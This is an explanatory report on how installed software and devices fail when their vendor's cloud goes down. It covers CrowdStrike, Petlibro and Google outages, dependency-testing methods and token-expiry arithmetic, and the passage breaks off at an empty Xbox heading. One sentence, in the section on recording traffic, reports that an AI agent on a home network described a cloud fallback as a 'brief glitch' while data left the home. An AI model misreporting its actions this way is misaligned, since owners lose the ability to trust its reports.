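# Installed Software That Fails With Its Vendor's Cloud, From Smart Homes to Local AI Agents

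## How separate installations come to fail together

Cloud-tethered software runs on a customer's own premises, often inside a device such as a thermostat or a door lock, but needs its vendor's servers for some or all of its functions. Customers buy and install their copies separately, and the copies are mostly independent of one another, but an outage at the vendor can stop all of them in the same minute.

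Separate installations fail together because of the route their commands take. *The Big Problem With Smart Home Devices That Depend On Cloud Servers* (Bonnett, 2026) describes how a smart home request goes over the internet to a distant server, which processes it and sends back an instruction for the device to carry out. This may happen even when the lamp is two metres from the speaker that picked up the request. Because the round trip is quick, owners can easily assume the device works on its own until the server goes down.

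### Three questions about a failure

Some outages like this end as soon as the vendor fixes a server, while others require thousands of people to press reset buttons. They differ in where the fault is, where someone must make the repair, and what damage remains afterward.

On 18 November 2025, the network of Cloudflare, which sits between many websites and their visitors, failed, and people trying to open those sites got error pages. Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a bug in the software that generates a settings file for its bot-detection system. The file doubled in size, spread across the network and broke the programs that had to read it. Engineers stopped the spread and restored an earlier version, and visitors then only had to reload the page. This ordinary website outage was a *shared failure*, meaning one fault in one place that many users depend on, repaired in that place.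 The fix was a *central repair*, meaning one that takes effect without work on each installation.

The CrowdStrike incident of July 2024 also began with a bad settings file. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs on organisations' computers and frequently receives detection data from CrowdStrike's cloud. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it at 05:27. Windows machines that ran a recent version of Falcon and were online during those 78 minutes could receive the file, and those that did saved it to their own disks.

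According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file called for a comparison against a 21st input value, but the code on the machine supplied only 20, so the software read past the end of the list in memory. The mismatch had gone unnoticed since February partly because earlier files had a wildcard ("match anything") in that position. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed Windows itself. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than one percent of all Windows machines.

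Withdrawing the file protected every machine that had not yet received it but did much less for the others, because a computer that crashes during start-up may not stay on the network long enough to download the good version. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to reboot first, preferably with a network cable, because a wired connection comes up faster than Wi-Fi. If the machine crashed again, someone had to start it in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. Machines with BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, might also need a recovery key, and some organisations had stored those keys on servers that had also crashed.

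CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July. It reported that more than 97% of its Windows sensors (the installed copies of Falcon) were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The reported percentages include sensors that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines back online by 24 July must have been lower than 97%.

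This was a *replicated failure*, in which many separate installations have the same fault and each must be repaired. The work on each machine is *local repair*. The failure also caused *residual damage*, which is harm that remains on or around an installation after the vendor's service is back. Airlines cancelled about 5,000 flights that day, and repairing the machines by deleting a file did not reverse those cancellations.

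Cloudflare's bad file also went to many machines, but Cloudflare ran all of them and could still reach them. CrowdStrike's customers owned the crashed computers, many of which could no longer download anything. So the "one place" in the definition of a shared failure depends on who can reach the broken machines, and it may cover data centres on several continents.

### Why a tethered device is a mixture

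A device that needs its vendor's cloud can fail in either way, or in both at once.

Google Home's outage in August 2026 was close to a purely shared failure. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google Home devices should now be up and running again* that speakers and displays stopped responding to voice commands, for some owners for most of 12 hours. Google resolved the problem, and Schenck doesn't mention owners having to do anything afterwards. The Home app on a phone could still control devices during the outage, so voice and app commands evidently depended on different things.

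Kaspersky's *Things of Internet* recounts how a misdirected firmware (built-in software) update disabled smart locks made by Lockstate and shut more than 200 Airbnb guests out of their rentals. Another remote update could not quickly fix the locks, so owners had to send them back for repair or wait for an engineer to bring a replacement. Either option took two to three weeks.

Petlibro, which makes automatic pet feeders, fountains and litter boxes, had both kinds of failure in one event on 11 and 12 August 2026. *An Update From York Wu, Petlibro Founder and CEO* attributes the outage to the company's cloud, where a backlog of data requests overloaded the servers' memory and cut the app off from the devices. Engineers repaired this shared failure centrally. Petlibro (2026) then told owners on its status page that their devices should reconnect automatically. Some did not, and their owners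 had to unplug the device for a minute and, if that failed, factory-reset it and add it to the app again. Owners of one model, the Polar wet-food feeder, also had to set up the feeding schedule again after a reset.

Petlibro designs its feeders to store the schedule on the device, so meals should have arrived even without the cloud. TechSpot's *Petlibro outage left some smart feeders offline and pets missing scheduled meals* (2026) collected posts from owners who said they had not, including some written the day after the company declared the service restored. Wu maintained that stored routines had worked on "the vast majority of devices". In a later FAQ, Petlibro acknowledged that some models keep poor time without the cloud, so their meals drift, and that a feeder that lost power while offline could fall further behind. The company has not said how many meals were missed, and owners whose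 feeders worked had little reason to post, so the extent of the problem is unclear.

Some of the damage fits neither kind of repair neatly. Feeding records that never reached the servers are gone. Some accounts also lost subscription benefits, and Petlibro said it would work through the remaining cases one by one. A vendor normally keeps such account records on its own servers, so it can correct them without visiting customers' homes, but the labour still grows with the number of customers, as it does in local repair.

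The proportions depend mostly on how much data the installation stores locally and whether the outage disturbs it. A smart speaker that sends each voice command to a server stores little that can go wrong. A feeder has a schedule, a clock and a record of which account it belongs to. These let it keep working for a while during an outage, but any of them can be wrong when the cloud returns, so the vendor has more to check afterwards.

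### What an installation needs from its vendor

A *vendor dependency* is one specific thing that an installation needs from the vendor. A single product usually has several, and they can fail separately. For a pet feeder with a camera, the main ones might look like this:

| Dependency | What the vendor provides | What the owner notices when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | Confirmation of who the user or device is | The app rejects a correct password |
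| Commands | A relay between the phone and the feeder | The "feed now" button does nothing |
| Settings | The schedule, time zone and portion sizes | Changes never reach the feeder |
| Certificates | Digital documents, with expiry dates, that prove a server really is the vendor's | The feeder refuses to connect although both ends are running |
| Licences | A record of what the customer has paid for | Video history or other paid features disappear |
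| Updates | New program code or data | Nothing at first, or a dead device if the update is bad |

Few products check all of these all of the time. After a successful sign-in the vendor's server issues a *token*, a time-limited digital credential, and the app or device presents the token with each later request in place of the password. When the token expires the installation has to obtain a new one. This gives sign-in outages an odd shape. Suppose tokens last 24 hours and expire at evenly spread times. A two-hour outage of the sign-in server then catches only about one installation in twelve, and everyone else notices nothing. With one-hour tokens, the same outage has caught every installation by the end of the first hour. (Short tokens have a security advantage, which is why vendors use them: a stolen one soon becomes useless.)

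*Caching* means keeping a local copy of something that normally comes from elsewhere. A pet feeder that caches its schedule can still dispense food on time when the internet is down. The most useful thing to cache is a *last-known-good copy*, the most recent valid settings or data, which the installation can fall back on when a new copy is missing or faulty. An ordinary cache helps when the vendor's service is unreachable, but it also stores anything harmful the vendor sends. The faulty CrowdStrike file was on each machine's disk, so it was still there after a reboot.

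Sooner or later an installation needs a check that it cannot complete. It can then *fail open*, carrying on without the check, or *fail closed*, refusing to run until the check succeeds. If a video editor that cannot reach its licence server fails open, someone whose subscription has lapsed gets some free editing; if it fails closed, a paying customer can miss a deadline because of a fault at the vendor. Failing open looks much less harmful for a licence, but it may not be for an office door that cannot confirm whether a dismissed employee's pass is still valid. The right choice therefore depends on the check. A product that fails closed on every check makes all its installations depend on the vendor's least reliable server.

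### Ten thousand feeders

Suppose a vendor has 10,000 feeders in people's homes, and each is out of action 0.1% of the time because of faults that affect only that home, such as a dead router or power adapter. The expected number down at any moment is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The actual number has a standard deviation of about 3 and exceeds 20 less than 0.2% of the time.

Now suppose the feeders never break but cannot work without the vendor's cloud, which is down 0.1% of the time, or about 8.8 hours a year. Each owner loses as many hours as before, and the average number of feeders down is still 10. But all 10,000 feeders are now down during those 8.8 hours, and none are down for the rest of the year. The standard deviation of the number down rises from about 3 to about 316. The ratio of the second standard deviation to the first is the square root of the number of feeders, so it grows as the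 vendor sells more feeders.

Both vendors have 99.9% availability, but they need quite different support departments. If each feeder's downtime comes as one fault a year, and each fault takes support staff 15 minutes, independent faults arrive at about 27 a day and take just under seven hours, which is one employee's work. A cloud outage causes all 10,000 faults at once, which is 2,500 hours of work. Most owners won't call, but if one in ten does, a support desk staffed for seven hours of work a day still gets 250 hours at once. Wu promised to enlarge Petlibro's support team to deal with its backlog of tickets.

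Spare feeders also don't help in the cloud outage, because a spare of the same make needs the same cloud. If faults were independent, a stock of 25 loan feeders would run short for only some minutes a year. The servers need spare capacity too, to handle a *reconnection surge*, the burst of requests when many installations return to a restored service at the same time. Petlibro restored its app at 6:30 on the first morning, and at 6:53 a flood of requests brought the system down again.

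The harm depends largely on whether the 8.8 hours of downtime come all at once. A hundred five-minute interruptions would hardly affect a cat, but a single long outage can make it miss a meal or two, and an owner who is away can't check the bowl. Real outages can also far exceed the yearly average. Petlibro's lasted about 38 hours from the first error to the all-clear, with intermittent service in between. At 0.1% downtime a year, that is more than four years' worth.

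The second calculation assumes that the vendor has its own cloud, but many vendors rent theirs. When Petnet's feeders missed meals in July 2016, the server that failed belonged to a third party, according to Chalkley (2016), *PetNet smart pet feeders break, leaving pets without food*. Petnet was renting it from Google. In October 2025, a disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to other companies, lasted from 11:48 PM Pacific time on the 19th to 2:20 PM the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. InfoQ (2025) attributes it to a latent defect in an automated system that managed the internet addresses of an AWS database service. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the affected services, and the disruption also affected Eight Sleep's internet-connected mattress covers. A household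 that buys a second feeder from another brand as a backup gets little extra protection if both brands rent from the same company in the same region.

### The parts of a local AI agent

A *local AI agent* is a program on the user's machine that acts on files, applications or devices by following an AI model's output. Like a feeder, it depends on both local and remote parts. The program executes commands on the user's machine, which usually also holds the files it edits and its saved sign-in token. The model is usually a *hosted model*, which runs on a provider's servers. The program sends it the user's instruction and any file contents that seem relevant. The model's output specifies an action, such as changing a line of code or running a test, and the program carries it out and sends back the result. This may repeat dozens of times in one task. *Tool servers*, which offer the agent more actions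 or data through a standard interface such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), can run on the user's machine or someone else's. A *remote policy*, a set of rules on what the agent may do, comes from a server, but the local program enforces it. Some users run a smaller model on their own hardware, which removes the largest of these dependencies but leaves the others. With a hosted model, an outage can stop the agent partway through a task, leaving the files as they were after the last completed action.

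## Finding and testing what a product needs from its vendor

Buyers rarely get a list of the servers a thermostat depends on, and the vendor's own engineers may not have a complete one. A tester can identify these dependencies by experiment. The tester lists the functions that matter, records the product's network traffic while it performs them, and matches each function to the vendor dependencies behind it. The tester then blocks those dependencies one at a time and writes down what the product does.

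### Listing functions and recording traffic

The list should describe what the owner gets, such as a warm house at seven in the morning, and how the owner asks for it. Jin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic*, distinguish control by a phone on the local network, by a phone outside it, by physical buttons, and by voice or sensors. Each kind of control needs its own line, because a thermostat's dial may work when its app does not. Apthorpe, Reisman and Feamster (2017), in *Closing the Blinds*, propose the sensible minimum that a smart thermostat should work at least as well as a traditional one when its server is down.

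Jin and colleagues recorded the network traffic of 77 devices by running tcpdump, a program that saves a copy of it, on the router. One script prompted the experimenter to perform each action and logged the start and end times. Another used those times to divide the recording into setup, use, idle time and deletion. Without the times, a tester couldn't tell whether a button press or a routine check had caused a burst of traffic. Setup belongs in the recording because an owner who factory-resets a device during an outage has to repeat it.

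Encryption hides most of the content, so the recording mainly shows which servers the device contacted, when, and how much data it exchanged. The servers' names come from DNS, the internet's directory, which a device normally checks before it connects. The recording also has to be long. Yadav, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Network Service Dependencies in Commodity Internet-of-Things Devices*, found that a Nest smoke alarm sent six packets a day and contacted its vendor twice, which an hour's recording would probably have missed.

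DNS lookups can also expose a dependency that leaves no other trace. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (2026) describes an experiment that forced an AI agent on a home network to fall back to the cloud. The agent reported just a "brief glitch", and only the DNS traffic showed that data had left the home.

The phone app has its own dependencies, and its code often contains the addresses of the vendor's servers. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (2026) describes a smart-home app last updated in April 2020. Thousands of people still have it installed, and their appliances still contact the cloud addresses its developer wrote into the code. By reading such addresses in an app's code, a tester can learn which servers to look for, including those the product contacts too rarely to appear in a week's traffic.

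### Matching functions to dependencies

A server's name may not reveal its purpose, so it helps to know what a vendor's cloud usually does. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2020) analysed Samsung's SmartThings platform in *Sovereign*. Its cloud keeps the identity of every device and app in the home, issues their access tokens, relays messages between them and enforces the rules on which of them may control what. The inventory lists each of these jobs separately.

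If a function can be reached by two routes, each route should be listed separately. *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (2026) describes devices on the Tuya platform, where the cloud checks remote commands and the device checks local ones. After an owner withdraws someone's access, the cloud refuses that person's commands, but the device can keep accepting their local key. A tester who tried only remote commands would learn nothing about the local check.

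The inventory should also record who runs each server and in which region. In *Deep Dive into the IoT Backend Ecosystem*, Saidi, Matic and colleagues (2022) mapped the internet-facing servers of 16 companies that provide clouds for connected devices. They worked out naming patterns from the companies' documentation, then searched security certificates and DNS records for matching servers. Six of the 16 relied on other companies' clouds. Bosch, Cisco and Sierra Wireless used AWS, PTC used AWS and Microsoft, and SAP and Siemens used AWS, Microsoft and Alibaba.

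Saidi and colleagues also had traffic records from a European internet provider with more than 15 million broadband lines. The records covered 7 December 2021, when AWS's region in Northern Virginia failed. The provider's customers received over 14.5% less data from one large device cloud's servers in the eastern United States. The number of homes in contact with those servers fell only slightly, because the devices kept trying to connect. A device can therefore send plenty of traffic while its service is down. Clouds that rent from AWS showed hardly any effect, since they mostly served these customers from European regions. These figures count bytes and homes, so they can't show whether any devices stopped working for their owners.

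Take an invented wall thermostat, the Marlow, which switches a boiler on and off. After a week of recording and a round of blocking, its inventory might look like this:

| Function | Vendor dependency | Who runs the server | Effect of blocking that server alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the temperature set on the dial | None found | – | None |
| Follow the weekly schedule | Clock time | Vendor | None until the thermostat restarts |
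| Change the schedule | Settings | Vendor, on a rented cloud | Changes never arrive |
| Change the temperature by phone | Command relay | Vendor, on a rented cloud | The app fails, even at home |
| Change the temperature by phone | Sign-in token | Vendor, on a rented cloud | None until the token expires |
| Start earlier on cold mornings | Weather forecast | A weather company | Heating starts at the usual time |

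### Blocking one dependency at a time

The last column takes the most work to fill in. In *Blocking without Breaking*, Mandalari, Dubois and colleagues (2021) collected similar information for 31 home devices, including two thermostats. They wanted to find out which servers each device could do without, so that owners could block those servers to protect their privacy. They blocked each server in turn at the router, powered the device on, waited two minutes for it to start, triggered its main function and checked automatically whether the function had worked. They ran each test at least ten times, restarting the device each time, and accepted a result only when 80% of the runs agreed.

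The repetition is necessary because home devices, and the scripts that check them, are unreliable even when nothing is wrong at the vendor. Suppose a check gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. The chance that at least eight of ten independent checks are wrong is about 0.008%, or one in 13,000. But the checks may not be independent. A run took about four minutes on average, so an hour's trouble at the vendor could spoil all ten.

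If a device still worked without a server, Mandalari and colleagues left that server blocked while they tested the next one. This catches substitutes. Suppose a thermostat can send its commands through either of two relays. Blocking each relay separately would make both look unnecessary, but leaving the first one blocked reveals that the thermostat needs the second. (Which relay gets the label "required" then depends on the order of testing, so the inventory should list them as a pair.)

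The 31 devices contacted 119 destinations and needed 57 of them. No device needed an advertiser or any other third party. The Nest thermostat needed two of the three servers it contacted. The Honeywell thermostat needed an extra server when the researchers also tested the function that adjusts the temperature to the weather, so a test that leaves out a function can miss a server the device needs.

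These results are limited evidence about outages. The phone that ran the apps was deliberately kept outside the home network, so for most devices "required" means required for remote control. A thermostat that lost remote control might still have kept the heating running. Mandalari and colleagues also left DNS and time servers open, so they could not have found a thermostat that stops when it can't get the time. They blocked all 62 unneeded destinations for a week, and all 217 daily function checks succeeded, but a test that short could miss a server that a device needs only once a year to renew a certificate.

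### Why pulling the cable is not enough

A shortcut is to unplug the router from the internet and see what still works. Researchers have done roughly that several times. Apthorpe and colleagues cut off seven devices in 2017 and found that four kept limited functions and three became completely unusable.

Yadav and colleagues ran a longer test on eight devices, disconnecting the internet for an hour, reconnecting it, then switching the router off and on. Without the internet, only a TP-Link plug and the Nest smoke alarm worked as usual. The Amazon and Google speakers responded to their wake words but could only tell the user to check the connection, and the apps for the other devices showed them as offline. The paper's abstract also says that a Hive thermostat stops working properly without a network, although its job seems purely local. This example is weak evidence because the equipment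 list contains only a Hive hub and a Hive motion sensor, and the results include no thermostat. The smoke alarm's success is also weak evidence because the alarm exchanged no packets during that hour and had not detected the outage.

In the largest of these tests, Lazzaro, De Angelis and colleagues (2024, *Is Your Kettle Smarter Than a Hacker?*) blocked internet access for 41 devices at the router and sent commands from a phone on the same network. The phone exchanged no local data with 22 of the devices. One of the 22, a Govee light strip, had a separate local interface for other programs, so 21 devices (51%) had no local connectivity.

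Lazzaro and colleagues conclude that these 21 do not comply with GP-TM-17, a recommendation from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that "the device should continue to function if the cloud back-end fails". It comes from ENISA's *Baseline Security Recommendations for IoT in the context of Critical Information Infrastructures* (2017), which is non-binding guidance. The European standard for home devices, ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024), draws on ENISA's recommendations and has its own clause on resilience to outages.

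The test doesn't fully support the conclusion. GP-TM-17 is about whether a device functions, but the researchers tested whether a phone could control it locally. A device without local app control may still have a working button or run a stored schedule, as Petlibro designs its feeders to do. The researchers tested a PetSafe feeder, one of the 21 devices, using its lock setting, so it is unknown whether the feeder would have dispensed food. The 51% is therefore the share of devices without local control, and the share that would stop functioning could be much smaller.

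Local control also carries a security risk. Of the 20 devices that had it, 15 accepted commands that the researchers had recorded and replayed, and an intruder on the home network could do the same.

Unplugging the cable doesn't reproduce a vendor outage well, even for the functions it does test. It cuts off the vendor, the time server, DNS and the weather forecast together, so it can't show which one mattered. It may also trigger a special offline mode. All the hubs that Yadav and colleagues tested sent many more diagnostic messages after the disconnection, presumably to find out what had gone wrong. If a device runs such a check when only its vendor is down, it will find that the internet connection works, and it may never switch to the offline mode that worked well in the test.

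An internet fault can also make a working product appear defective. During the month covered by *A Remote WiFi Performance Tool* (2026), one site lost contact with the internet for 39 minutes while its own router answered all 92 checks. The tool could place the fault beyond the router because it probed the router and outside servers separately. A tester should run the same probes to distinguish an internet outage from a defect in the thermostat.

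### The six conditions

A useful test covers a lost internet connection, as well as vendor servers that are unreachable, return errors or respond slowly. It also restarts the product during the outage and continues the outage until after the product's credentials expire.

Unplugging the router's outside line while the local network keeps running produces the "no internet" condition. For an unreachable vendor, the router should discard traffic to the vendor's servers and let everything else through. Discarding the traffic leaves the device waiting until it gives up, as a dead server often does. Mandalari and colleagues instead blocked a named server by answering the device's DNS lookup with the device's own address, so the connection probably failed at once.

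It is hard for an outsider to make the server return errors. The connection is encrypted and the device should check the server's certificate, so a tester can't simply impersonate the vendor. Jin and colleagues found that 23 of 40 devices checked certificates improperly. A tester might succeed with one of those, but the improper check is a worse problem than failing in an outage. The vendor can easily run the test by pointing the product at a test server that returns errors. An outsider without the vendor's help should write "not tested" on the sheet.

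Slowness is easier to simulate, because a router can delay every packet without decrypting it. This imitates a congested network fairly well. But an overloaded server may accept a connection promptly and then take a minute to answer, and simulating that again requires a test server.

A restart wipes whatever the device held only in working memory. One plug that Lazzaro and colleagues tested, a Tapo, exchanged a new key with its app each time it restarted. A restarted device probably loses the time too. Among the devices Yadav and colleagues observed using the internet's standard time protocol, all but the TP-Link plug got the time from their manufacturers' own servers, which a vendor outage might also take down. They restarted the devices only after the internet was back, so their study doesn't show what happens when a device restarts during an outage. In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but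 Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) tested AI agents that run smart homes in a full power outage, which is different from a vendor outage.

A test may have to run for a long time to outlast a product's credentials. In *Security Risks Introduced by Weak Authentication in Smart Home IoT Systems*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) tested six devices and found that cameras still accepted the same sign-in after 48 hours and the other devices after 72, even when the router was rebooted. A weekend's test could therefore end well before any credential expires. However, they studied how apps control devices while the cloud works normally, and the credential that a device presents to its vendor may have quite a different lifetime. A vendor can issue short-lived credentials for the test, but anyone else has to wait for the normal ones to expire.

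### A filled-in test sheet

The fault table in *Real-World Deployment and Performance Characterisation of Fog-Based Deep Learning* (2026) is a good model for the sheet. It covers a system that predicts temperatures in refrigerated supply chains, and lists each fault's cause, duration, recovery and effect on data. A flat sensor battery halted predictions for 16.9 hours, until someone replaced it. A 22.4-hour internet outage affected only remote access.

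Suppose the Marlow's vendor runs the test and sets the pass criteria in advance. The thermostat passes if its dial and schedule keep working and it recovers without the owner's help. The vendor's servers stay unreachable during the restart and the long outage.

| Condition | Duration | Dial | Schedule | Phone app at home | After service returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No internet | 4 hours | Works | Works | "Offline" at once | Reconnected in 2 minutes |
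| Vendor unreachable | 4 hours | Works | Works | "Offline" after 60 seconds | Reconnected in 2 to 9 minutes |
| Vendor returns errors | 4 hours | Works | Missed the 17:00 change | Rejects a correct password | Schedule blank until the owner re-entered it |
| Answers delayed by 30 seconds | 4 hours | Up to 30 seconds late | Works | Shows an old temperature | Normal at once |
| Restart during the outage | 4 hours | Works | Stopped, clock lost | "Offline" | Schedule resumed in 3 minutes |
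| Outage longer than the 7-day token | 8 days | Works | Works | "Offline" | Offline until the owner signed in again |

This thermostat fails four of the six conditions, but it would have passed a test that consisted only of pulling the cable. The causes are ordinary programming mistakes. The Marlow's software treats an error message from the settings server as a new, empty schedule. It also waits for the vendor's reply before it reads the dial, which nobody notices when replies take a tenth of a second. The blank schedule and the expired token are the two expensive failures because they need local repair.

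Running an eight-day outage test ten times in a row would take 80 days, so it is better to test ten thermostats side by side. The sheet should also give the firmware version, since an update can change any of these results.

### Watching the recovery

When the tester restores the service, nobody should touch the device. The results should include how long each function takes to recover. An "online" label in the app doesn't prove that every function works again.

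An hour may be too short a wait for devices to recover. In the hour after Yadav and colleagues reconnected the internet, the Google speaker used only some of its normal protocols, which they took as a sign that it was only partly functional. The TP-Link plug and a D-Link motion sensor sent only DNS lookups and requests for the time, perhaps because they needed a correct clock before connecting to anything else. The devices' total traffic after reconnection was nearly ten times as great when the researchers had also restarted the router as when they had only disconnected the internet. Because recovery can vary with the type of outage, a tester has to watch it separately for each of the six conditions.

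The same study shows how easily a tester can lose track of a device. After the router restarted, the Amazon speaker joined the university's open Wi-Fi and disappeared from the recording. During an earlier month-long recording, the D-Link sensor partly failed after one day, and nobody noticed at the time. Removing other networks and checking every function just before the outage would prevent both problems.

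Testers can estimate the size of a reconnection surge from a few thermostats on a bench, though so few can't produce one. If a Marlow makes 40 requests in its first minute back online and the vendor has sold 200,000 of them, the servers could receive 8 million requests in that minute, or about 133,000 a second.

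## When sign-in and licence checks fail

The Marlow thermostat went offline when its seven-day token expired during an eight-day outage, although nothing in it had broken. Sign-in and licence checks often fail like this, some time after an outage begins. The timing depends on details that owners rarely see, such as how long a credential lasts, when the program renews it and how the program handles an unexpected reply.

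### From first sign-in to refusal

When someone signs in to a heating app with a password, the vendor's sign-in server often sends back two tokens. The app sends the *access token* with each request, and it may last only an hour. The *refresh token* lasts for weeks or months, and the app uses it only to get a new access token without asking for the password again. Local AI agents that use a hosted model often sign in the same way, and Anthropic's Claude had sign-in failures in 2026.

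When the owner turns up the heating, the app sends the command and the access token to a command server, which checks the token. If the token carries a digital signature, the server can verify the signature and read the expiry time by itself, even while the sign-in service is down. Otherwise it has to look up the token or the account in a central service, and that lookup may fail during the outage.

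The app renews its access token at or before expiry by sending its refresh token to the sign-in server. If the sign-in server is down, the app can keep using the old access token until it expires. After that, the command server rejects the token, normally with HTTP error 401, which means the request lacks valid credentials. The app should then try to renew once more, and ask for the password only if the sign-in server rejects the refresh token.

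A licence check has similar steps. The program tells the vendor's server which account and product it is running, receives a signed licence, often with an end date, and saves it to disk. The difference is that the customer's own machine usually decides whether a saved licence is valid, so in principle it needs no server until the licence runs out. (An expired certificate can stop either kind of check before it begins.)

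If the sign-in server stops, people who are signing in for the first time or setting up a device after a factory reset immediately find that they cannot get in. Any function that needs a central lookup also fails at once. Everyone else loses access as their tokens expire, over minutes or days.

Some installations fail only after a restart. A program may keep its token only in working memory, or it may sign in again at every launch even when a valid token is on the disk. If a game checks its licence only at launch, someone already playing can continue but can't reopen the game after quitting. A device that loses the time when it restarts can't check whether its tokens have expired. Restarting, which is most people's first remedy, can therefore break an installation that would have kept working through the outage.

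CIT Geneseo's *Google Authentication Outage* (2022), a notice on a university's status page, reports that on 12 December 2022 existing connections to Google's mail, calendar and file storage worked, but new sign-ins failed with a message that the login credentials could not be verified. A user who believed the message and signed out to try again would have lost a working connection.

### How many installations fail, and when

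Three numbers determine the share of installations that an outage disrupts: the token's lifetime L, the fraction r of that lifetime after which the program renews the token, and the outage's duration D. With r = 1 the program waits until the token expires, and with r = 0.5 it renews the token halfway through its lifetime.

If renewals are evenly spread, the ages of the tokens at any moment are evenly spread between 0 and rL. A token of age a has L − a left, so it expires during the outage if a is greater than L − D. The ages that meet this condition run from L − D up to rL, which is a span of D − (1 − r)L out of a total of rL. So by the end of the outage

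failed share = (D − (1 − r)L) / (rL)

where any result below 0 counts as 0 and any result above 1 counts as 1. The earlier example of a two-hour outage that catches one installation in twelve is the case L = 24 hours and r = 1.

In a 16-hour outage, two thirds of installations with 24-hour tokens fail (16/24) if the program renews each token only when it expires. If the program renews halfway through each token's life, one third fail ((16 − 12)/12). A 30-day licence that the program renews every day always has at least 29 days left, so no installation fails.

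| Token or licence | First failures | Failed after 47 minutes | Failed after 16 hours | All failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, renewed at expiry | At once | 78% | 100% | After 1 hour |
| 1 hour, renewed at half-life | After 30 minutes | 57% | 100% | After 1 hour |
| 24 hours, renewed at expiry | At once | 3% | 67% | After 24 hours |
| 24 hours, renewed at half-life | After 12 hours | 0% | 33% | After 24 hours |
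| 30 days, renewed daily | After 29 days | 0% | 0% | After 30 days |

Renewing tokens early reduces lost time by more than it reduces the number of failures, because the installations that still fail do so later. If an outage of length D is no longer than the token lifetime L, and tokens are renewed after a fraction r of that lifetime, the average time lost per installation is (D − (1 − r)L)² / (2rL), or zero if no tokens expire. With 24-hour tokens and a 16-hour outage, that is 5 hours 20 minutes with renewal at expiry and 40 minutes with renewal halfway through the token's lifetime. Renewing at the halfway point halves the number of failures and cuts the lost time to an eighth, while only doubling the number of renewal requests the vendor handles.

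The formula assumes that tokens expire at evenly spread times, but expiry times can easily cluster. If a power cut ends at eight in the morning and every thermostat in a town gets a new 24-hour token within a minute, they will all request another at about eight the next day. A five-minute fault at that moment could leave every thermostat that waits for expiry without a valid token. Vendors can prevent this by having each device renew its token at a slightly random age. Laptops and consoles are also off much of the time and don't renew then, so more of them will have expired tokens than the formula predicts.

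### Errors and silence

A program is more likely to misinterpret an error message from a server than no response at all, and it may act on that message. When the server doesn't respond, the program waits, gives up and, if its programmers planned for this, carries on with what it has stored.

Web error codes that begin with 5 indicate a fault at the server, while a 401 indicates a problem with the credential. A program should keep its token after a 5xx error and replace it after a 401. But it may delete a valid refresh token if a sign-in server that can't reach its own database replies that the credential is invalid, or if the programmer wrote one routine for every kind of error. Even if the server recovers ten minutes later, the installation can't renew its sign-in, and its owner has to sign in again. This is a nuisance on a phone, but for an unattended screen in a shop window, someone has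 to go there with a password. The shared failure has become a replicated one, repeated in each installation that deleted its token. The Marlow lost its schedule in a similar way, by treating an error as an empty schedule.

A server that doesn't respond can also do harm, because a program has to wait before it can conclude that no answer is coming. If the program runs several checks in a row and waits a minute each time it contacts a dead server, it can delay checks that have nothing to do with that server. An error would have let it move on in a fraction of a second. Each check therefore needs a short time limit, and a failed check shouldn't delay the others or affect their results.

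### Google, 14 December 2020

Google's outage of December 2020 shows what happens when servers need a central lookup for every request. For 47 minutes, from 03:46 to 04:33 Pacific time, Google could not issue credentials or look up account data for any Google user account, according to its incident report, quoted in The Interface (2020). Google's preliminary statement, preserved in IsDown's *Google Cloud Infrastructure Components Incident #20013* (2020), had put the outage at 50 minutes.

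The fault lay in the User ID Service, which keeps a unique identifier for every account (SecurityWeek, *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage*). SiliconANGLE's *Google blames last week's outage on Google User ID Service error* (2020) traces the cause to Google's automated system for allocating storage, which recorded the service's usage as zero. After a grace period, the system cut the service's storage allowance. The account data then went out of date, and the service failed closed, rejecting requests for security reasons.

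Google could no longer verify who was making a request, so it returned 5xx errors on "virtually all authenticated traffic". An unexpired token was little help, since the servers that received it still needed to look up the account. If they had needed only a signature and an expiry date, and tokens had lasted 24 hours, about 3% of tokens would have expired during the 47-minute outage. Requests that didn't depend on the lookup failed much less often. According to Google's report, as excerpted in GitLab's *2020-12-14 Google services are intermittently available* (2020), the outage affected only about 15% of requests to Google's Cloud Storage, those that used one of three kinds of authentication.

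Smart-home controls failed almost immediately. Android Authority (2020) listed Google's Nest home-device services as down at 6:48 Eastern time, two minutes after the outage began, by Google's later account. Fortune (2020) quotes a user who had to turn on the bedside lights by hand because Google Home was down. *Smart House Cloud Control Outage*, a forum thread for the home-automation program openHAB that is apparently about the same outage, repeats a news outlet's finding that a Nest Hub display could not control a connected heater.

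These few reports show that home devices stopped responding, but not how many homes had trouble. They describe a loss of control by voice, app or display. The bedside lights still had a working switch, and none of the reports shows that a thermostat stopped heating.

Fortune reports that Google's status page showed no problems for about the first half hour of the outage. Owners who checked it would reasonably have started looking for a fault at home. IT World Canada lists changes from Google's report, including slower rollout of global quota changes and more reliable ways to post public notices when an outage affects internal tools. Google also planned to limit how far a User ID Service failure could interrupt its cloud services.

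### Xbox, 26–27 July 2026

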